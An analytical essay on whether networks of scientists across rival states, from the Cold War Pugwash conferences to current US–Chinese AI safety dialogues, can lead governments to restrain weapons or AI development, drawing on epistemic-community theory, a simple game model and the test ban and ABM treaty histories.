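# Expert communities across rival states as a source of research restraint, from Pugwash to AI

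## What expert networks across rival states are supposed to do

Scientists who work for rival states sometimes agree about what nobody should build, test or publish. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met outside official channels and discussed weapons their governments were developing. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) from China and the United States now hold similar meetings. The hope is that participants will persuade their governments to hold back.

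Restraint means deciding not to develop, test, publish or release something that one could, or deciding to delay or limit it. A state that has no uranium therefore shows no restraint by not building a bomb. Laboratories, journals and companies can practise restraint, as can governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about states that develop powerful AI, treats restraint as something a state might commit to, partly to lower the risk that a frightened rival attacks first. The paper leaves open how two or more states could practise it together, and whether it is worth the trade-offs compared with other ways of lowering that risk.

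### Who counts as an expert community

Political scientists call a network of the relevant kind an epistemic community ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). The standard definition comes from Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community in his sense is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field, whose members share:

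- values, which give them a reason to act at all
- causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which policies would change it
- tests of validity, meaning agreed ways of deciding whether a claim in their field is sound
- a policy aim, to which they apply their skills because they think people will be better off for it

Suppose some AI researchers want no country to train systems above a certain level of capability. They would meet the definition if they cared more about avoiding a disaster than about who builds such systems first, believed that developers would lose control of them, agreed on which experiments would prove that belief wrong, and pressed for the same limit. Agreeing on the danger would not be enough, because two researchers can consider a system equally dangerous and one of them can still conclude that his country should build it first.

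Unlike members of an epistemic community, members of a profession share methods and a body of knowledge but no commitment to a cause. Economists are a profession; Haas suggests that the Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. Members of a lobby want the same thing but need not agree on how the world works. Haas distinguishes an epistemic community from a lobby by how each would respond if evidence undermined its causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while a lobby would carry on. In the regulation of whaling, one of the cases in the same journal issue, the scientists who studied whales, the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied on the issue were three separate groups.

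An epistemic community also differs from a circle of friends, though the two are easy to confuse among scientists who have known each other for decades. Friends trust each other, which helps, but they may share no theory of what makes a weapon dangerous and want nothing in particular from their governments. Members of an epistemic community need not be friends or even meet regularly, because they can exchange ideas through journals and conferences.

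The withdrawal test is demanding, and outsiders will find it hard to apply. Researchers seldom see their fears clearly refuted, and those who have built careers on a cause have reasons to explain away anomalies. The definition also does not require the experts to be right, since Haas studies their influence regardless of the quality of their advice.

An expert community can also exist within one country. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces the idea of nuclear arms control to a group of American experts. The US government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two states built them into the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which are interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Adler describes the American group as several factions that shared some common ground against the same rivals. If he is right,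 restraint across borders can begin without a single, harmonious world community.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks between rival states by who takes part. Around 1980 the US diplomat Joseph Montville began to call official diplomacy "Track One" and everything unofficial "Track Two", according to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, a post from the Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) in Ottawa. Track I dialogue means official talks between governments, and Track II dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from different states, which cannot bind governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses "track 1.5" for talks that officials join in an unofficial capacity, alongside outside experts.

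In practice the tracks overlap. Burgess and Burgess (2010), in *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, describe how Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay organisation, began with informal conversations between Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels and ended up running the peace talks. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists and has supported US–Chinese dialogues on AI, also reports in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that participants generally expect each other to brief their governments afterwards, even when no official was in the room.

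Officials do not always welcome Track II initiatives. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, recalled that he had been "often somewhat leery" of Track II and had more than once told his staff to inform a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with an initiative. Peter Jones, a scholar at the University of Ottawa, quotes him in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) and then describes what practitioners call the autonomy dilemma. Participants with close ties to government can carry ideas into it but tend to think as officials do, while independent participants think more freely but lack officials' acquaintance and trust.

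### From a meeting to a lasting practice

The claim that expert networks produce restraint is really a claim about a chain of events, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. **Experts from the rival states meet.** Attendance lists, travel records and joint papers show whether they did.
2. **They come to agree.** A common statement is a start. Better evidence shows what each side believed beforehand and afterwards, in publications, letters, interviews or surveys.
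3. **Each group persuades its own government.** This takes material from inside the state, such as minutes and briefing papers, or the careers of participants who later took office.
4. **The governments act.** A treaty or an order records a decision; budgets, sites and test records show whether anyone carried it out.
5. **The practice lasts.** Showing this takes years of observation and some form of verification, meaning ways of checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word.

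Persuasion has to succeed in at least two political systems, which may have little in common. It can also fail at any of the five steps. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded (an invented figure), all five would succeed about one time in six. This suggests why a great many meetings might have little effect on policy.

Dalia Dassa Kaye found roughly that pattern in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study of Track II security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia for RAND, a US research organisation. In the Middle East alone, about 750 people took part in some 100 events during the 1990s. Kaye divides the process into socialisation, in which a small elite takes on new ideas; filtering, in which the ideas reach parliaments, the media and the public; and policy adjustment. The process often stalled at filtering. Dramatic changes of policy were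 rare, and some participants went home with a worse opinion of the adversary. Results were somewhat better in South Asia, where India and Pakistan put into effect several measures that Track II groups had discussed first, including an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. Most of these dialogues aimed at regional security in general, and many of the participants were soldiers and policy specialists, so the results carry over to scientists only loosely, but they suggest that the number of meetings is a poor measure of influence on policy.

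### Contact, agreement and restraint

Founders Pledge complains that public discussion of Track II is often "extremely fuzzy", with much talk of trust and common ground but little explanation of how either would change what a state does. Much of the fuzziness comes from failing to distinguish between contact among scientists, agreement among them, and restraint that would not have happened otherwise.

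Contact is the easiest to measure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, although most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author. A joint paper shows that two research groups worked together, but not that they discussed what either country should refrain from building.

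Agreement requires more, and it matters who is agreeing. Ding (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, notes that the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and that China co-sponsored an American-led United Nations resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in 2024. These are agreements between governments, and they don't show whether scientists were involved or whether any laboratory did anything differently afterward.

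Restraint is the hardest effect to establish, because a government may abandon a weapon because it was too expensive or didn't work, then sign a ban on it and publicly credit scientists with the decision. Crediting a network with the outcome runs into the counterfactual problem, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

For years before the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, Iranians and Westerners discussed the nuclear question in Track II meetings, and some of them later took part in the official negotiations. Jones, in his Global Brief article, judges that the dialogues probably did not cause the deal but "most certainly" helped to set the stage, since the officials already knew each other and each other's concerns. That seems plausible, but the overlap in people fits equally well with the dialogues having mattered less, since governments that had already decided to negotiate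 would naturally choose people who knew the other side. Records of when each government decided to negotiate, and why it picked its negotiators, could help show which explanation is right.

Haas calls the remedy "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members, establishes what they believed, traces what they did, looks for credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and tests rival explanations. He also recommends comparing countries with and without an active community, and the years before and after it became active. Restraint is also difficult to study because the researcher must explain something that did not happen, which requires showing that the state had the means to go ahead and was likely to use them. The confidentiality of Track II meetings adds to the difficulty, as do vague aims. CIPS observes that organisers who never state their goals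 will struggle to tell whether they achieved them.

### The Cold War setting

For some four decades, blocs led by the United States and the Soviet Union faced each other. Both powers built nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them, and did much of the work in secret laboratories whose staff could not freely write to their counterparts abroad. The Soviet state was especially closed. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, quoted by Founders Pledge, says it guarded even basic figures on the balance of forces so tightly that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts to learn them.

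Few channels connected experts in the two blocs. Governments sometimes sent scientists to official talks, such as the 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts on nuclear tests. Unofficial channels included the Dartmouth Conferences and Pugwash, a series of meetings of scientists from both blocs. Western expectations could be naive. Adler cites Johan Holst's remark that Westerners often thought they could convince the Easterners "by logical argument". Because contact was scarce, one conversation might give a participant information that was available nowhere else, but a government could also control who went and guess what they would say.

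### One community of AI researchers, or several

AI researchers today have far more ways to reach each other. Many publish openly, and a researcher in Beijing can read a paper from California on the day it appears. It is uncertain whether researchers in the United States, China and other countries form one epistemic community, several overlapping ones, or several separate ones.

How much restraint experts can produce depends on whether they form a single community, overlapping communities or separate ones. A single community could bring the same proposal to several governments at once. Overlapping communities might agree, for example, that AI systems should not help anyone make a biological weapon, but disagree over whether the leading country should slow down. Restraint would then be possible on the narrow points where they agree. Separate communities could write papers together for years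 without producing any restraint.

An expert community does seem to exist, though perhaps a small one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) of people who work on AI safety, particularly those with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and in longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. Ahmed and colleagues found an epistemic community with close networks, a shared jargon and a large influence on policy for its size, and they saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. Such a group may find it easy to agree internally, but whether Chinese researchers belong to it, or want to, is a separate question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still describes bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety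 as "an important first step". Ding points to a forum that already includes some of them, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of discussions between American and Chinese scientists.

The chain also looks different for AI. Private companies lead the field, so a scientist who persuades a government may still have to persuade a firm, and persuading a firm may bring some restraint without any government. Verification is harder too. Founders Pledge notes that satellite images reveal little about software, which makes it easy to overestimate what a rival has, though the hardware that runs the software may leave traces.

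No one kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Theory can specify when experts should matter, and therefore what to look for. Cold War archives and memoirs come closest to showing persuasion, though memoirists tend to overstate their own importance. The Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972 is a case in which the chain failed, and it can help show which link broke. Institutional records show whether scientific contact survived political pressure, and codes of conduct drafted jointly by Chinese and Western life scientists show what they could agree to in writing. Testimony from scientists under authoritarian rule bears on whether they are free to make any commitments.

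For AI, publication and career data measure contact between researchers in rival states. Surveys and release decisions show how far researchers share norms (expectations about what members of a group should and should not do) and act on them. Joint statements record what prominent people are willing to sign. A dispute such as the one in 2026 over a sanctions rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, can show whether researchers stand by one another when doing so means giving something up.

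## Theory: how a shared community of experts could produce restraint

Leaders have ministries, intelligence services and habits of their own, but Haas thinks they still listen to a network of scientists, even one with members in a rival state, when they don't know what their interests are. He argues that on technical matters they often can't identify them until someone has explained the problem, and whoever explains it gains some influence over what they do next. Many theories of international relations assume instead that a government knows its interests and only has to work out how to pursue them.

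### From uncertainty to a seat in the bureaucracy

Haas's account has three stages: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

Uncertainty makes leaders look for advice. Haas, following the political scientist Alexander George, defines uncertainty as having to choose without adequate information about the situation, or without the general knowledge needed to predict the result of each option. Leaders may not realise how little they understand, so they often seek help only after a failed policy or a crisis. A crisis also disrupts ordinary politics. Leaders who cannot tell who would gain or lose from a policy cannot tell which allies it would bring them, and officials have less reason to insist on routines that have stopped working. Scientists sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that newspapers report.

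When policymakers ask for advice, experts interpret the problem for them. The ozone layer is one of Haas's cases. Ministers could not see it or judge for themselves whether industrial chemicals threatened it, so they could not know what their countries stood to lose. Atmospheric scientists told them and helped identify specific policies. Experts can also influence a decision by ruling out some options before leaders choose.

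Institutionalisation begins when members of the community take posts in advisory bodies, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Their influence can then outlast the crisis that brought them in, because organisations seldom reopen old choices unless something goes wrong. Haas mentions a Norwegian ministry that reused its tanker safety rules for offshore oil rigs in the 1970s. An expert who helps write a rule may therefore shape officials' decisions years after leaving.

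Experts do not have to go through all this in every capital. They can also persuade a single government, which then influences the others.

### An American idea that spread

Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* traces how nuclear arms control spread from a group of American experts, who first influenced their own government, to the Soviet Union. Nuclear strategy was extremely uncertain because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. Leaders could not learn from experience what one would be like or how to prevent it, so they relied on theories and abstract models. Civilians with no military record could compete with generals because the generals had no battlefield evidence about nuclear war either.

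Several groups competed for the government's attention, and Adler considers two the most influential. The arms controllers, whose view Bernard Brodie had anticipated in 1946, held that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring an attack. Their rivals, like William Borden in 1946, expected states to fight with nuclear weapons and thought one side could win. Smaller groups wanted total disarmament or a world government. Most senior officers found the arms controllers' theories "odd" because they seemed to imply that American forces should perhaps not even target Soviet forces.

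Adler compares what happened next to evolution. Experts generated competing ideas, the government selected some, officials kept those ideas in use, and the ideas spread abroad. A good argument can fail in such a process if no one in power has a use for it when it is made.

Jerome Wiesner's career shows how an expert's belief could reach government. He was staff director of the Gaither study, a 1950s review of American defences, and then sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. He later wrote that the study had convinced him that nothing could really protect the American population in a global nuclear war, and that enormous loss of life was unavoidable as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American effort. This is a causal belief in Haas's sense, and Wiesner held it in a job where he might advise a president.

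How the idea spread to a rival state is harder to explain than how Washington adopted it. A government can question its own experts and dismiss them if it doesn't trust them. When the same idea comes from an adversary, officials must ask whose interests it serves, and a state that lags in a technology may see a proposal to freeze it as a proposal that the state stay behind. Scientists in the receiving state can help by checking the reasoning and telling their own government whether it is sound.

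### Access in closed and open states

How easily scientists get a hearing depends on how their state makes decisions. Matthew Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) examines Soviet and Russian security policy before and after the political opening of the late 1980s. In a centralised state, few outsiders reach the leader, but those who do can change policy quickly because hardly anyone can obstruct it. In an open state, outsiders get a hearing more easily, but so do their opponents, and each has less influence.

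Evangelista finds that a network of disarmament advocates from several countries had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989 the advocates could promote their policies more freely but had less success getting them carried out. The political opening also made it easier for opponents of disarmament to find partners on the other side of the former East-West divide.

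A project to monitor nuclear tests with seismic instruments shows how Washington differed from Moscow. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, ran it with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, supported it. Most top American officials were unenthusiastic, but this made little difference because officials lower down handled the paperwork under their usual rules. The export of sensitive equipment went rather smoothly, though there was trouble with the visas. Dispersed authority in Washington protected the project from hostile leaders, but it also meant that no single person could have turned it into policy by approving it.

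Joint restraint requires influence in both states at about the same time. Evangelista's evidence on this point is discouraging. A mass movement in Kazakhstan against nuclear tests had no effect on American test plans, and Evgenii Velikhov, a Soviet physicist in the network, joked about flying a hundred thousand Kazakhs to Washington to demonstrate at the White House. A few years later, American members of the network helped bring about President Clinton's reversal of his predecessors' policy on nuclear testing, but they gained this influence just as their Russian counterparts were losing theirs.

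Conversely, if a state becomes more centralised, outsiders should find it harder to gain access to policymakers, but those who succeed should have more influence, provided there is an opening for policy change at all. Policies adopted quickly may not last, since a leader who can adopt a policy alone can also drop it, as can a successor. For AI, this suggests that Chinese researchers might need to persuade only a few people at the top, while American researchers would have to win over officials, legislators and companies, and then keep their support.

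### When restraint pays

Suppose experts have convinced two governments that an arms race would hurt them both. Each might race anyway, for fear that the other will. A simple model with invented numbers shows when better information can prevent such a race. Each government chooses to restrain itself or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other faces the same payoffs.

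| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is the best outcome for both. The worst is to hold back alone. Let *p* be the probability, in this government's estimate, that the other side restrains. Its expected payoffs are then:

- if it restrains: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- if it races: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

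If a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from racing, so restraint is at least as good when *p* ≥ 2/3. At 50 percent, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that neither side did. At 80 percent, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers joint restraint but holds back only if it expects the other to do so.

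Experts could help produce restraint by changing either what a government expects from its rival or what it thinks the outcomes are worth. The second is closer to what Haas has in mind. He describes the information experts provide as accounts of how physical or social processes work and what would follow from a given action, and he explicitly excludes guesses about other people's intentions. Such accounts can lower the threshold for restraint. If experts show that a mutual race is worth 1 to the government instead of 2, the government needs to put the chance that its rival will hold back at only 1/2. The threshold also falls to 1/2 if a mutual race is still worth 2 but the government learns that holding back alone would be less harmful than it feared, worth 1 instead of 0.

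Facts about the technology can also change expectations indirectly. If one government learns that a race would be ruinous, and knows that its rival has learned the same, it has more reason to expect restraint. But the rival's choice also depends on what it expects, so each government has to consider what the other thinks. If the two are briefed separately and in private, each has to guess what the other knows. A joint report by scientists from both countries removes some of the guesswork, provided each government knows the other has read it. A community that spans both countries therefore has an advantage over two national communities that happen to reach the same conclusion. Some uncertainty remains, because a government can read a report and disregard it, and scientists who can't speak freely are poor sources of information about their government's intentions.

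If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing has an expected payoff of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Restraint is then at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, or *p* ≥ 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no belief about the rival makes restraint the better choice. Even a government that is certain the other side will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race and get 2 each when both could have got 4 by holding back. Assurances do not help, because a government that believes them can exploit its rival by racing.

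Information from experts can therefore solve the assurance problem but not the prisoner's dilemma, provided that governments have the payoffs right. If governments have overestimated the gain from racing alone, experts can correct the mistake and show that an apparent prisoner's dilemma is really an assurance problem. Researchers who warn that developers would lose control of very capable AI in effect make this argument, since a system its owner can't control is worth little to the owner. Better knowledge can also undermine cooperation. Haas mentions attempts to coordinate policy on international commodity trade, which collapsed after new research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

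When the prize really is 5, restraint requires more than a change in beliefs. Monitoring can shorten the lead of a state that cheats, and penalties can reduce what it gains. Repetition also helps. Suppose both governments face the same choice every year, and each threatens to race forever once the other has raced. A cheat then gets 5 once and 2 every year afterwards, instead of 4 every year, so restraint is at least as good as cheating for any government that values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. This works only if each side can see what the other did and a single year's lead does not decide the contest. Scientists can help by designing the monitoring, as the seismologists did, but governments still have to let the instruments in.

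### Interests and bargains

Realists explain what states do more simply, by power and self-interest. In their view, leaders know what they want, choose experts who will recommend it, and ignore the rest. Haas concedes much of this. He accepts that some leaders ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and blame the experts if it goes wrong. Earlier studies had found that scientists' effect on American policy was slight and short-lived at best. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry found that agreement among British and American economists after the Second World War made a difference only on matters far from political controversy. That is worrying for anyone hoping for restraint in weapons or AI, where controversy is hard to avoid.

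Haas replies that a leader who doesn't know which course serves his interests can't select experts by their conclusions, and that experts brought in for show may change policy in ways the leader did not intend. Experts do sometimes resist their employers. In the ozone case, corporate atmospheric scientists stuck to their scientific beliefs even though these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. Haas's replies work best for new problems. Once an arms race has been under way for some years, most leaders will have formed a view of their interests and can choose advisers who share it.

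In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish version of their conclusion to the journal issue, Adler and Haas (1992) suggest that international cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create. Experts would then supply the content of an agreement, and states would use their power to back it. This is plausible, but it makes the experts' contribution harder to separate from the states'.

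The influence of experts may also explain how cooperation begins better than it explains how it ends. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian scientists and strategists in the 1990s, examines how they supported joint nuclear programmes. Many of those programmes eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high politics and changing national interests. Both accounts could be correct, since scientists could have started programmes that politicians later allowed to lapse. In the model's terms, experts can bring two governments to the point where restraint is in their interest, but they can't stop a new government from seeing the payoffs differently.

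In a commentary that Haas introduces in the same issue, James Sebenius compares the epistemic community approach with negotiation analysis, the study of when parties can find a deal and how they divide the gains. Bargaining alone seems to explain many agreements. Two sides sign when each prefers the deal to no deal, even if they disagree about what makes a weapon dangerous, and they can often reach such a deal by trading things they value differently.

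*The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a bargain of this kind, struck inside the Nixon administration as well as with Moscow. Officials supported the treaty for incompatible reasons. Some thought missile defences dangerous and wanted permanent limits. Others, in the Defense Department, accepted limits because Congress would not fund the system they wanted, and hoped the United States would pull ahead in the technology in the meantime. If this is right, Adler's arms controllers supplied part of the case for the treaty, but some of its supporters had little use for their theory.

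Those who believe in expert influence can reply that someone had to think of the deal before anyone could bargain over it. Experts may also change what a negotiator thinks his country would lose without an agreement. Bargaining theorists usually start from the parties' goals, while Haas tries to explain where those goals came from, so both accounts can be true of the same treaty. To judge how much each explains, a historian would need to know what leaders wanted before the experts reached them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the evidence on Soviet motives as limited and mixed.

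### How much agreement a community needs

The factions in Adler's account fit Haas's definition only loosely, and later reviewers of the literature, including the political scientist Mai'a Cross, have continued to ask how cohesive a community must be. Hardly any group will qualify if the requirement is too strict, but if it is too loose, the term covers any collection of educated people with a goal. Evangelista makes a similar complaint about a study of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, whose "epistemic community" included politicians, scholars and journalists at several levels of the Soviet system. He doubts that the concept added anything to the study, which he otherwise thinks is fine.

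Divisions among experts can weaken their influence. Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into rival camps, politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does. A leader can then choose the camp that suits him, as realists expect. However, experts can work together without agreeing about everything. Scientists who favoured full disarmament were able to work with strategists who wanted to keep a stable nuclear balance because both groups supported arms control as the next step, even though the scientists saw it as a temporary measure.

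Alliances between experts who want the same restraint for different reasons are easier to build across borders than full agreement, but they are likely to be less durable. An American who wants a pause in AI development to improve safety and a Chinese colleague who wants one because his country is behind could sign the same proposal, but they would probably disagree about continuing the pause once China had caught up. Each government would also have reason to ask what motivated the other side, since a rival that wants restraint only until it catches up offers little assurance about what it will do afterwards.

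### What theory alone cannot settle

The model gives a threshold for restraint, but not the numbers needed to calculate it. A more serious problem is that a race between two governments looks the same from outside whether they are in an assurance problem with too little trust or in a prisoner's dilemma. Joint scientific reports might help in an assurance problem but would be nearly useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where the governments need inspections, penalties or a smaller prize. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing what leaders believed they would gain by racing alone. Their public statements are a poor guide, because a government that intends to exploit its rival's restraint has a strong incentive to say that it wants peace.

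Theory also cannot show whether a leader followed his experts or picked ones who already agreed with him, but the two explanations predict different historical records. If experts changed a leader's mind, papers from before and after they advised him should show different estimates of what a weapon would do or what a race would cost, and the change should come before the decision. If he picked experts who agreed with him, the decision should come first, and he should have stopped consulting advisers who objected.

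## Archives and memoirs: Pugwash and the nuclear agreements

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are the best-known attempt by scientists to slow an arms race from both sides at once. American and Soviet scientists began meeting at the conferences in 1957. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash* (2025) repeats the common claim that these meetings laid the foundations for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. *What is Pugwash?*, by the movement's own organisation for students and young professionals, ISYP, adds the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

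The surviving records show clearly who met, and fairly clearly that some Soviet scientists changed their minds about missile defence. They provide much weaker evidence about whether Soviet leaders acted differently as a result.

### From a manifesto to a fishing village

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was much more powerful than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone and killed one of them. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces the origins of Pugwash to the alarm that followed, when scientists began to challenge official assurances that fallout posed little danger to health.

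On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London. Eleven people had signed it, most of them Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein. They warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the future of the human race in doubt, and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Russell had worked closely on the text with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the communist-run World Federation of Scientific Workers. But Russell insisted that the conference keep its distance from the federation, because any hint of leftism would ruin the conference in the West.

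The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton paid for the conference, which took place two years later on his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) reports that twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including four scientists from the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists could attend only because of the political thaw after Stalin's death, so contact between the experts depended on government permission from the start.

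### Invitations, privacy and money

A Continuing Committee ran Pugwash between conferences. From 1958 it had nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist based in London, was its secretary general until 1973. The committee decided whom to invite, often on the recommendation of someone already involved. Guests came as individuals and debated in private, and the organisers afterwards published a statement of findings and recommendations.

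Privacy let participants try out a proposal without committing anyone to it. Rotblat described Pugwash in 1967 as a channel "through which ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". The conferences soon became too big for much of this kind of discussion. Attendance had reached 175 by 1962, so the organisers added working groups, study groups and small symposia where people could go into detail.

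Funding the conferences was difficult both politically and practically. Eaton funded the first, second and fifth, but the American public came to regard his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet, and the committee broke with him to protect its reputation for neutrality. An Austrian foundation paid most of the cost of two early meetings. During the 1960s the host country's national academy of sciences usually paid, which made funding steadier but gave institutions close to governments a larger role.

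Access to governments also improved. The British founders were outsiders whom British officials distrusted, but by the early 1960s senior advisers were attending the conferences. Alison Kraft, in *From Dissent to Diplomacy* (2022), treats the Moscow conference of late 1960 as a breakthrough in East-West dialogue. Some scientists also passed messages on directly. In September 1960 Szilard (1960), a Hungarian-American physicist who had helped start the atomic bomb project, gave copies of his correspondence with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to William Foster, who soon became head of the US disarmament agency. Such letters show that information reached an official, but not that he acted on it.

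### Sealed boxes for a test ban

By 1962 the test ban talks had stalled over how to detect underground explosions. A distant seismometer picks up an underground test as a faint tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious event. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, compared with the 20 the Americans suggested. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Time's *World test ban chronology* counts 353 meetings of the three-power talks before the Soviet delegation walked out in January 1962.

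In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London proposed that each country accept unmanned seismic stations in its earthquake zones. The Federation of American Scientists explained in its March 1963 newsletter that the recording equipment would be sealed so that the host could not alter the data, and that an international body or the other side would have some control over it. Stations close to an earthquake zone would record tremors more clearly than instruments thousands of kilometres away, leaving fewer unexplained events to inspect. They also could not observe their surroundings as a visiting inspector could.

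The Soviet government took up the idea within months. Washington was cautious and treated the boxes as a supplement to inspections and its own detection systems. Both sides made concessions on inspections. The Soviet Union again offered three a year, and the Americans, who had wanted between ten and twelve, came down to seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that spring that they had got no further.

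Scientists from both sides had met and agreed on a specific proposal, and one government had adopted it, but the treaty of August 1963 did not use it. The three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, partly because officials thought seismic monitoring inadequate, so the treaty did not need sealed boxes for verification. If the scientists' proposal helped, it was probably by keeping the talks going, and it is hard to say how much the talks needed that help.

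Scientific work by governments explains much of the change in the American position. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and Khrushchev had agreed to hold the 1958 Geneva conference, which compared the main ways of detecting tests. In the summer of 1962, weeks before the London conference, President Kennedy had new seismic results from VELA, a US government research programme. According to *Meeting on Nuclear Test Ban*, a record of his discussions on 1 August, he asked senior advisers to study the results, and his officials debated how far to change the American position because of them. So the US government was already reconsidering how many inspections it needed before the Pugwash scientists made their proposal.

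The Soviet motive is less clear. Khrushchev may have believed that sealed boxes would work. He may also have liked a proposal that made him look flexible while keeping foreign inspectors out, and American signatures on the text would have helped with that.

The 1963 treaty lasted and greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to stop the development of new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

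### The argument against missile defence

Pugwash more plausibly influenced the ABM Treaty. In January 1964 two Americans, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, arguing that defences against ballistic missiles would make the arms race worse. Many Soviet listeners found this conclusion perverse because they saw nothing threatening about defence.

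In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study for funders of work to reduce the risk of war, Rani divides the American argument into two parts. The first concerns the arms race. If one side builds interceptors, the other's simplest and cheapest response is to build more warheads until it can overwhelm them. Both sides then spend more without becoming safer.

The second part concerns crises. As a hypothetical example, suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack would leave its victim with only 200, and each side's interceptors can stop 200.

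- A country that waits for its rival to fire everything can stop 200 warheads, and the other 800 get through.
- A country that strikes first faces only the 200 warheads that its rival has left, and may be able to stop them all.

A defence that is almost useless against a full attack could therefore be good enough against a weakened retaliation. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to fire first and would know that the other did too. Without interceptors, 200 warheads would get through in retaliation however well the surprise attack went, which should be enough to deter it.

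The argument against interceptors assumes that safety comes from each side's ability to retaliate. Soviet strategists at the time still planned to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, so they would not object to interceptors for rewarding a first strike. The American scientists therefore had to explain the reasoning behind mutual deterrence as well as their opinion of interceptors.

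### From Udaipur to the ABM Treaty

Much of the persuasion happened outside the large conferences. A smaller Soviet–American study group met from 1964 to 1975 under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, with Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, leading the Soviet side. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who took part, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group sometimes met in the Academy's Presidium.

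There is good evidence that minds changed in these meetings. Rani, drawing on Matthew Evangelista's research, reports that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after attributed the change to the informal meetings in between. Some Soviet scientists also read the argument in American journals, but those articles discussed American interests. At the meetings, people they had come to trust could explain why limits would benefit the Soviet Union.

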